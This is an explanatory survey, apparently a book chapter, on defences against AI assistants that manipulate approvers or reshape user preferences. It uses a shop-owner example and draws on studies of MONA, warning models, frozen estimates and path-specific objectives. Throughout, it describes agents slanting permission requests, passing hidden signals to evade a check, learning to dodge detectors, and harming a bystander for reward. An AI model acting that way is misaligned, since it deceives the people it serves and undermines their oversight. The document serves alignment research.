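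Slanting a payroll request takes only one step. The assistant writes the request, Dana approves it, and the 10 points count as immediate reward, so slanting still gains 2 points a request, or 24 over a year. If the developer replaces the 10 points with an overseer's estimate of the switch's value, the assistant gains by misleading the overseer instead. A permission request consists mostly of explaining an action, and Farquhar and colleagues note that this kind of hacking is more likely when an agent can explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer judges it.

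The incentive to influence the approver also depends on the size of a step. If one step covers a whole conversation with Dana, the assistant can use the first message to make her more receptive and be rewarded for the fourth. If every message is a separate step, the assistant's reward for the first message is only that message's own score. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than what the overseer can evaluate accurately.

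#### Whether the overseer should see the results

Unlike Liang and colleagues, who want raters to know how things turned out, Farquhar and colleagues want overseers to judge without that knowledge. In one of the loan experiments, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the approval was a score of the result. The agent quickly learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy through its tone, even though it was still optimising a single step. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. They prefer to deal with deceptive single steps by other means.

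The harm in rewarding Dana's assistant for a result a year later depends on the result. The assistant can do little to change the correction fees on a bank statement except choose a better supplier, so basing its reward on them does little harm. It can easily influence Dana's satisfaction after a year, and basing its reward on that would reward the gradual shaping that MONA is meant to prevent.

#### What the method loses

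An agent trained with MONA can't learn useful strategies that the overseer doesn't foresee. If a payroll supplier quietly gives better terms to shops that ask for a quote in January, an assistant with ordinary training could discover this, but a MONA assistant would learn it only if the overseer already suspected it. Farquhar and colleagues considered this loss too great for the systems of early 2025, which were weak enough for developers to catch most problems by monitoring. Their advice is for much more capable systems and for special cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

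An imperfect overseer may reduce performance more. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this in the box-pushing grid, where the original approval came from a policy known to be good. In the published data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9%. When Heath replaced the ideal approval with a model trained to predict it, the best version still never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. The agent may have been undertrained, because his training runs had at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original.

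MONA also doesn't address what happens outside training. It doesn't remove habits the model already had, such as writing "last chance" in a subject line. Choosing between trained versions by their approval rates would bring the incentive back, as it would with equal rewards.

### Taking the description away from the agent

The developer can also leave the reward as it is and reduce how many extra approvals the assistant can gain by slanting its requests. For a payroll switch, the assistant could choose the supplier's offer, and a separate program could use it to fill in a fixed form with the monthly price, every fee, the contract length, the three-year cost and the real deadline.

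The form doesn't have to remove the whole effect. At the current rate of checking, the assistant loses by slanting an ordinary request if doing so adds less than 10 percentage points to the chance of approval. If the form reduced that increase from 30 points to 5, the assistant would lose 0.5 on each slanted request.

In *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), language models acting as approvers caught 98% of harmful requests when trusted software described the action, but only 30% when the agent described it. The tests included no human approvers. Neutral descriptions may help people less, because they remove the agent's influence without making anyone pay attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who read only neutral descriptions still approved many of the excess actions.

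Someone also has to decide what each action means in plain language. The same paper describes a program that labels software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, based on the description from each tool's maker. On 100 tools it had not seen before, including some chosen for their ambiguity, a language model's action labels exactly matched those of human reviewers 69% of the time and agreed on the main action 90% of the time. But the method relies on the maker's description, and a supplier's description of its own fees may be as slanted as the assistant's.

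A form for each action doesn't stop the assistant from splitting a switch of payroll supplier into small steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links the current request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequences. When the assistant asks to let the old payroll contract lapse, the screen could show Dana that the assistant has already opened an account with a new supplier and copied the staff records across, and that approving this request would complete the switch.

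The form can also leave out things that Dana would want to know. The assistant may have noticed that the new program handles weekend workers badly, but if the form has no space for this, she won't find out. A comment box would fix that, but the assistant could slant what it writes there. A reasonable compromise is to put the comments after the facts, label them as the assistant's, and focus the developer's checks on them.

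Even with perfect forms, the assistant still chooses which offers reach Dana and when, so the developer would also need to set fixed dates for requests and keep a record of the offers the assistant rejected.

### Grants that expire

Slanting a request for a year's standing permission gained the assistant 20.6 points, ten times as much as slanting an ordinary request. With shorter grants, the assistant gains less from slanting each request but asks more often. With one contract a month, slanting a request for an $n$-month grant gains $1.8n - 1$ points. The table assumes that slanting works equally well each time and that the developer still checks one request in twenty.

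| Length of grant | Gain from one slanted request | Requests a year | Gain over a year | Deduction needed to deter slanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20.6 | 1 | 20.6 | 432 |
| 3 months | 4.4 | 4 | 17.6 | 108 |
| 1 month | 0.8 | 12 | 9.6 | 36 |

Expiry therefore removes little of the total incentive, since moving from a year to three months lowers the yearly gain by only 3 points. Its main benefit is making the incentive easier to counter. The deduction needed falls to a quarter of its previous size, a reviewer has four messages to inspect instead of one, and Dana can look at three months of switches before she decides again. Slanting also has to raise the chance of approval by about 5.6 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of 1.4.

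Shorter grants mean more requests for Dana, and tired people approve by reflex. Limiting what a grant covers may suit her better than shortening it. For example, she could allow two switches a year, in software that holds no staff or customer data, with no contract longer than 12 months. The assistant gains less from winning a narrow grant, and Dana doesn't need to renew it as often.

Refusals need similar rules. The assistant needs only one yes, so it has a reason to keep asking. The developer could limit it to one request per offer each quarter, unless the terms change. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that boundaries stay in place when an agent changes its plan. If Dana refused the payroll switch, her refusal would then also cover opening an account with the new supplier. The drawback is that the assistant must sometimes drop a good idea because Dana refused an earlier, worse version.

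### A second model that warns the approver

A warning model reads the conversation between an agent and a person and tells the person privately when it detects manipulation. It can't block anything, and the person still decides. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested preregistered hypotheses about such a model in a study of 120 people.

Each participant made four decisions with the help of an AI: which candidate to hire, what file access to give a coding agent, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two decisions, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a high-fee fund or getting access to the person's whole home folder. In the other two, it gave honest help. Half of the design included a warning model, which was weaker than the AI it monitored.

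The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without warnings and 30.4% with them. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access, 38 for the board decision and 19 for hiring, though the hiring difference could have been chance.

The warnings also made people more suspicious of honest help. The share of people who made the appropriate decision with the honest AI fell by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The warning model sometimes flagged a fair discussion of two candidates as steering, and it flagged sound advice about average returns as suspicious because some participants cared about the worst case. The effect was milder on the file decision, which is the closest to Dana's. People who hesitated there usually offered something narrower, such as uploading only the files the agent needed. Wachowiak and colleagues treated the drop in appropriate decisions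 as an exploratory question, so the 8.6-point figure is less firmly established than the main result.

If a warning model halved the 30 percentage points that slanting adds to Dana's approval rate, slanting would still gain the assistant 0.5 per request. Adding a fixed form might reduce the effect below the 10 points at which slanting breaks even, but the study doesn't cover that combination.

It also tested an AI instructed to manipulate, not one that had learned to do so from its reward. If the developer keeps training Dana's assistant for approval while the warning model advises her, the slants that win the most approvals will be those the warning model misses. In the same way, the agent in the apple room learned to move its blocks without alerting the detector. The warning model would work better as a safeguard after training, or as a test of whether to release the assistant, which Uesato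 and colleagues suggest as a use for their detector. If the developer then retrained the assistant until it passed, the test would become part of the training.

The warning model may itself be open to persuasion. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six leading language models tasks such as choosing the best of four second-hand listings, one of them a scam. The models succeeded about 70% of the time without advice, and a malicious adviser lowered their success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points. But the models could usually tell harmful proposals from helpful ones when asked to estimate the value of what the adviser proposed. This suggests having the warning model estimate what a payroll switch is worth to Dana before it judges the message.

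A weak warning model may still be useful. In simulated conversations between language models, Wachowiak and colleagues found that manipulation succeeded 34.7% of the time without warnings, 13.5% with warnings from a model no more capable than the target, and 10.8% with warnings from a model as capable as the manipulator. Honest agents lost more in these simulations, 14.8 percentage points on average.

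The conversations with real people lasted 9 to 11 turns, but Dana would receive warnings for years. Many would be about honest requests, and Dana may come to dismiss them as readily as users of coding agents approve familiar prompts.

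## Removing the incentive to change preferences

The inferring assistant raises its score over a year from 60 to 89 by moving Dana to bundles until she likes them. This works because the score depends on her reactions, which reflect her tastes at the time. Most of the proposed remedies base the score on different tastes, such as those she had at the start or those she would have had without the assistant.

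### Scoring by a fixed estimate

Everitt and colleagues propose learning a model of the user's preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the system for the clicks the model predicts instead of the user's real clicks. For Dana's assistant, the main line of the diagram becomes

$$\text{action} \to \text{predicted reactions} \to \text{reward},$$

with a second arrow into the predicted reactions from the estimate of her original taste. The assistant's actions still affect her later taste, but no arrow leads from that taste to the reward, so the graphical test finds no instrumental control incentive on it. However fond of bundles she becomes, pushing them no longer pays.

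The obvious drawback is that the estimate goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics of their own accord and occasionally clicks on political articles. A system that relies on the old model would still rarely recommend them. Carroll and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which a therapy chatbot learns what a man called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would then encourage those patterns, even if he had been about to question them.

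A frozen estimate can also lead an agent to keep a person's tastes from changing, as when Dana's assistant talks her out of a bundle she has begun to want. Carroll and colleagues find the same incentive in a cooking game that a person plays with a robot. The person can put onions into pots or carry finished soups to the counter, and comes to enjoy each job more by doing it. Suppose the robot's reward uses the tastes of someone who at first cares only about carrying soups. If that person goes toward the onions, the robot earns the most reward by blocking the way, even when an extra onion would raise their joint score, because someone who starts to like onions will carry fewer soups. If the reward follows the person's current tastes, the robot blocks the plates instead, because each soup takes three onions and a person who enjoys onions therefore has more to enjoy.

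### The poet

The fixed estimate has a less obvious flaw, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he finds he hates it.

If an assistant scores everything by Derek's original wishes, its best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would score each step at −10 once his preferences had changed. The assistant gains nothing from that change, so it has no instrumental control incentive on his preferences. They change as a side effect of the life he originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues still count this as an incentive for influence, because their broader definition requires only that every optimal policy change the person.

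Suppose that when the assistant is installed in Dana's shop, she wants the lowest price on everything, whatever the trouble, so it switches suppliers whenever that saves her a few pounds. By autumn she is sick of new passwords and invoices and would rather pay more than keep switching. The assistant still scores very well on the estimate of her preferences that was frozen at installation. Carroll and colleagues show that an assistant with such an objective can do arbitrarily badly when judged by the person's later preferences.

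### Ignoring one causal path

A designer can let the agent's estimate of a person's preferences change over time, but only as her preferences would have changed without the agent. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this idea for "delicate state", the parts of the world that are both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Its examples include political beliefs and market prices, where the law may forbid deliberate influence. Everything else is "robust state", which the agent may use freely.

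Let $Z$ be the delicate state, $a$ the action under consideration and $\bar a$ a default action. The path-specific objective scores $a$ by

$$\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

the total reward that would follow if the agent took action $a$ while $Z$ developed as it would have under $\bar a$. The definition of an instrumental control incentive kept the agent's action and swapped in the variable's value under another action. This objective does the reverse, trying out different actions while the delicate variable keeps its default course. The effect of the action that runs through $Z$ drops out of the score, and all its other effects still count.

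Suppose the default for Dana's assistant is to renew every contract on its old terms. If her taste would have stayed the same under that default, a year of bundles scores 12 and the assistant sticks to custom contracts. If a visit to a friend's shop would have won her over to bundles after four months, each month of bundles scores 8 from the fifth month on. The assistant then does best to supply custom contracts for four months and bundles for eight, for a total score of $4 \times 5 + 8 \times 8 = 84$. It gains nothing by hiding bundles from her or by trying to change her taste sooner, since any bundle before the fifth month scores 1.

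Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent walking to a melting ice cream. The long path takes too much time and earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but someone is standing on it. An ordinary agent barges that person into the river, which earns nothing in itself, then takes the short path and earns 10. The designers did not think to include a penalty of 11 for barging, so the agent's true result is −1.

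The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and plans as though the person will stay put. On that assumption, barging wouldn't open the short path, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1. Another version acts at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then takes the short path. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 if barging carries a penalty of 11. Refusing the short path after an accident would lower the reward, and the person would still have been knocked into the river.

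The same would hold for Dana. If the assistant moved her to a bundle by mistake and she came to like it, an objective that restarts from her current preferences would lead it to supply bundles from then on. The assistant would benefit from the change even though it had no incentive to cause it.

### Readers who drift anyway

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, where an outer loop copies the most successful recommenders. They treated readers' interests as delicate and readers' loyalty as robust, reasoning that a news service may win loyalty by serving people well but shouldn't reshape their interests. When the outer loop compared recommenders, it used the interests readers would have had by default instead of their actual ones.

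They estimated those default interests in three ways. One simulated how interests would have changed under random recommendations, another assumed that each reader's favourite topic grew slightly at every step, and the last kept the starting interests fixed, like the frozen model. All three slowed the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts, though the simulated baseline slowed it slightly more. Accuracy fell very little, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

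But readers' interests still drifted. In this simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations cause some drift. An accurate recommender causes more because it repeats the topics people like. Moving learners between copies of the environment, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more drift because it made the recommenders more accurate.

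Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. For example, if the articles that interest a reader most also radicalise that reader, an agent that recommends them will do harm even if it has no incentive to radicalise anyone. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already live with influences pulling in many directions. Stability is hard to prove, though a counterexample can disprove it.

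The objective is also hard to compute. For Dana, the developer needs to know how she would rate a bundle in June if she had spent the spring on her old contracts and kept her old taste, while everything else was as the bundle had made it. No real customer is ever in that position, even in an experiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify these effects. The developer can estimate them with a simulation or extra assumptions, but the estimate is then only as good as they are.

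### The goal that would have resulted

Armstrong and colleagues use the same kind of counterfactual to repair learning processes that an agent can rig. In their example, an agent is told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't influence its goal. If it refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own goal. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't influence its goal. The agent could still put its own note in the envelope, but the note would be no evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

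In general, the designer chooses a default policy, and the agent's goal is whatever the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, because the goal depends only on the world and the default policy.

Counterfactual learners of this kind scored better in the earlier grid experiments, where a child asks a parent about careers. Their default was to walk straight to the mother, so their goal was whatever she would say. They earned more than the ordinary learners, which asked a pointless question, avoided asking, or consulted the nearer parent. When the parents always gave the same answer, both kinds of learner found the same policy and earned 5.2. Part of the counterfactual learners' advantage comes from the scoring, since the default policy that defines their goal also defines the correct answer. The experiment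 shows that such an agent pursues the chosen goal without pointless questions or evasion, but not that the mother was the right person to ask.

The developer of Dana's assistant could define its goal as the answer she would have given at the end of the year if it had sent her only renewal reminders. Nobody can observe Dana's answer, whereas the child can work out what the mother would say. The best available substitute is the answers of similar customers who receive only reminders. Those answers show what shop owners like Dana tend to want, which may not be what she would have wanted.

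### Remedies that don't carry over to recommenders

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that remedies of this kind fail for recommender systems. They examine several proposals against reward tampering, including counterfactual agents, and find that these all assume uninformativity, meaning that the hidden quantity that defines the right reward does not affect what the agent observes next. In a recommender, the hidden quantity is the user's interests, which affect the next observation because it includes whether the user clicked. Hiding clicks from the system would restore the assumption, but the system could then no longer learn which recommendations work.

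The objection is clearest for a system whose goal is to collect clicks. That goal is already fixed, as a permanent formula for Dana's satisfaction score would be, so a counterfactual cannot make it any more fixed.

The argument does not defeat the path-specific objective, which allows delicate state to affect the rest of the world. Wherever Dana's taste matters, including in her ratings, this objective replaces the real course of her taste with the default one. But it needs an explicit model of her taste and of how it would have changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard the frozen model as the one remedy for reward tampering that might transfer, but they have doubts about it because a designer has to learn a detailed model of someone's preferences and let it evolve naturally, without making it depend on behaviour that the system has already influenced.

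### Estimating the shift and penalising it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) contains the most developed attempt at such a model. It proposes that designers predict, before releasing a recommender, how it would change its users.

The method starts from records of which items past users saw and which they chose. A neural network takes a user's history and outputs probabilities for that user's next preferences. Nobody can observe those preferences, so the researchers assume a known rule for how people choose given their preferences, and train the network so that its predicted preferences make the recorded choices likely. To test a new recommender, they let it pick the next items for a simulated user, draw a choice from the model, add that choice to the history, and repeat. This forecasts how the user's preferences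 would change.

The forecast alone doesn't say whether a shift is bad. The researchers therefore define "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful, and measure how far the forecast departs from them. A crude version counts any departure from the user's initial preferences. A better one uses natural shifts, which they approximate by how preferences would move under random recommendations. The distance is

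$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) - \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\big],$$

where $\hat r_t(u)$ is the value, to someone with preferences $u$, of the item the user chose at step $t$. The preferences $u_t^{\pi}$ are those the recommender has induced, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ are the safe ones. The distance is large when people enjoy what they get only because the system has changed them.

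For the year of bundles, each of the last 11 months scores 8 by Dana's new taste and 1 by her old one, so the distance is 77. If the developer subtracts the distance multiplied by a weight $w$, the year scores $89 - 77w$, which falls below the 60 for custom contracts once $w$ exceeds about 0.38. At a weight of 1, the bundles score 12, the same as if the developer had used her natural taste throughout. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 therefore shifts the assistant's score from one based on whatever taste Dana has at the time to one based on the taste she would have had anyway.

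The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues tests this on simulated users whose preferences follow a model from economics. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards one spot, and one optimised only for the next click did the same to a lesser degree. Preferences that shifted naturally stayed spread out and drifted the other way. By the paper's own metric, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the next-click one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender still generated engagement. The learned model predicted shifts almost as well as a model given the simulation's true rules.

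A recommender trained to stay close to safe shifts should score well on a metric that rewards staying close to them, so the second comparison mainly shows that the training worked. The forecast's accuracy is the more useful result, but it depends on varied past data, because the model must predict how people would respond to a recommender none of them has used. The researchers also say that their list of safe shifts is bound to be incomplete, so the penalty will apply to some harmless changes. For example, if Dana came to prefer bundles because she learned from a correct comparison that one bill saves an evening a month, the distance would still be 77.

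### Shortening the horizon

If only one or two months count towards the score, the assistant scores lower if it shifts Dana's taste. The developer doesn't need to do any extra modelling or take a view on what she would have wanted. But a short horizon leaves the later harms of influence out of the score, as well as the later gains.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a news service that can show misleading headlines. A reader who trusts the service clicks on them more than on ordinary news, then becomes disillusioned and gets less out of everything the service offers. A system that looks one step ahead shows a trusting reader the misleading headline every time, whereas a system with a longer horizon shows ordinary news until the last step, when no later steps remain for the loss of trust to affect.

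Dana's assistant has the same problem with the summary that oversells a new supplier, which raises her score from 5 to 7 for one month and lowers it to 4 afterwards. Overselling increases her total score if the assistant counts only one or two months. From three months on it no longer does, but shifting her taste to bundles does, so the assistant has an incentive to manipulate her at every horizon. With other numbers, there might be horizons between the two at which neither raises the total, but Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence. One-step training with a far-sighted overseer, as in MONA, would let the overseer penalize the loss of trust, but only if the overseer foresees it.

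A frozen estimate also fails in the headlines example. It scores every step as if the reader still trusted the service, so the highest-scoring policy is to show misleading headlines forever. Similarly, if the frozen model of Dana predicts her ratings of the summaries as well as of the contracts, it predicts a rating of 7 for an overselling summary every month, or 84 over the year. The real Dana, who feels misled after the first month, would give ratings that total 51. A developer who freezes an estimate should therefore use it to score only the contracts, and have someone check the summaries against the facts.

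### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation should count. For each, they work out a best policy in five small problems: Bob and the conspiracy theories, Derek, the misleading headlines, the tired woman with the fitness program, and a man whom an assistant can frighten into drinking more water. When several policies tie for best, they report the one that looks worst.

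The last column counts the problems in which that policy always does nothing, given the starting points in the paper. For the headlines, doing nothing means showing ordinary news.

| Objective | What it rewards | Influence it leaves | Does nothing in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, as the person scores it at the time | Any change that pays off within the horizon, as with Bob | 2 of 5 |
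| Final reward | Every step, as the person scores it at the end | Any change that makes the final verdict kinder, even with one step | 2 of 5 |
| Initial reward | Every step, as the person would have scored it at the start | Holding tastes in place; pushing Derek into poetry | 2 of 5 |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, as the person would have scored it had the agent done nothing | Derek's poetry; misleading headlines | 2 of 5 |
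| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's natural course unchanged | None, by construction | 5 of 5 |
| Myopic reward | The present step only, as the person scores it now | Whatever pays at once, such as misleading headlines | 2 of 5 |
| Privileged reward | Every step, by one state of mind that the designer picks as correct | Changes that the chosen state of mind favours | Depends on the choice |
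| ParetoUD | Policies that every possible state of mind rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Only changes that none of them objects to | 4 of 5 |

The path-specific objective and the penalty on induced shifts are closest to the fourth row. Ordinary RLHF resembles the second row, as explained earlier, or the sixth when each answer stands alone.

The last column shows that the two objectives that most reliably prevent unwanted influence are also the two that almost always recommend inaction. The count doesn't measure quality, because doing nothing is the right answer for Bob.

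ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy qualifies only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. From the qualifying policies, the agent picks one for which any alternative rated higher in some states of mind is rated lower in others. ParetoUD still allows influence, as in the water example, where every version of the man accepts a moderate push.

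If doing nothing means that Dana's assistant renews her contracts on their old terms, moving her to a bundle would fail the test, because the Dana who misses telephone support would rate it lower than her old contracts. Getting a lower price from a supplier she already uses would pass, since she would welcome it whether or not she likes bundles. The assistant could negotiate prices all year, but it could never suggest a change on which her present and possible future selves disagree.

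### Influence that remains and help that is lost

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective avoids this conflict. A designer can allow only help that nobody could object to, but the agent may then do very little. The alternative is to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and the designer may get that decision wrong.

How much usefulness an agent loses under a cautious score depends on its purpose. People use a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot in order to change, so a rule against influence would remove most of its value, and its designer has to specify which changes count as progress. Dana wants cheaper software and fewer letters, so her developer can use a cautious score without losing much. The most practical version is probably one that scores only the contracts, using an estimate of her taste that stays fixed for a year.

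Scoring an assistant against a frozen estimate of customers' preferences still prevents some useful help. Suppose 3 in 10 customers would prefer a bundle if they saw an accurate comparison. The assistant gains nothing by showing them one, and its score might fall. The developer could instead send the comparison once a year, in a fixed form, and ask each customer to choose before estimating their preferences again. Customers with good reason to change could then do so without the assistant gaining anything by persuading them. This works only if the assistant's horizon ends before the new estimate begins. Otherwise the assistant gains by influencing customers' choices beforehand, for example by talking them out of bundles shortly before the developer asks.

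The developer could also ask Dana what sort of influence she wants, a question simple enough to put on the installation screen. She might want to hear the case for bundles once a year but never read praise of them in her monthly summary. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't express such wishes directly, because it scores the agent's actions and not changes in the person, and they suggest extending it. Dana's answer would be a kind of permission, and if the assistant could later ask her to widen it, the assistant would have a reason to influence her reply.
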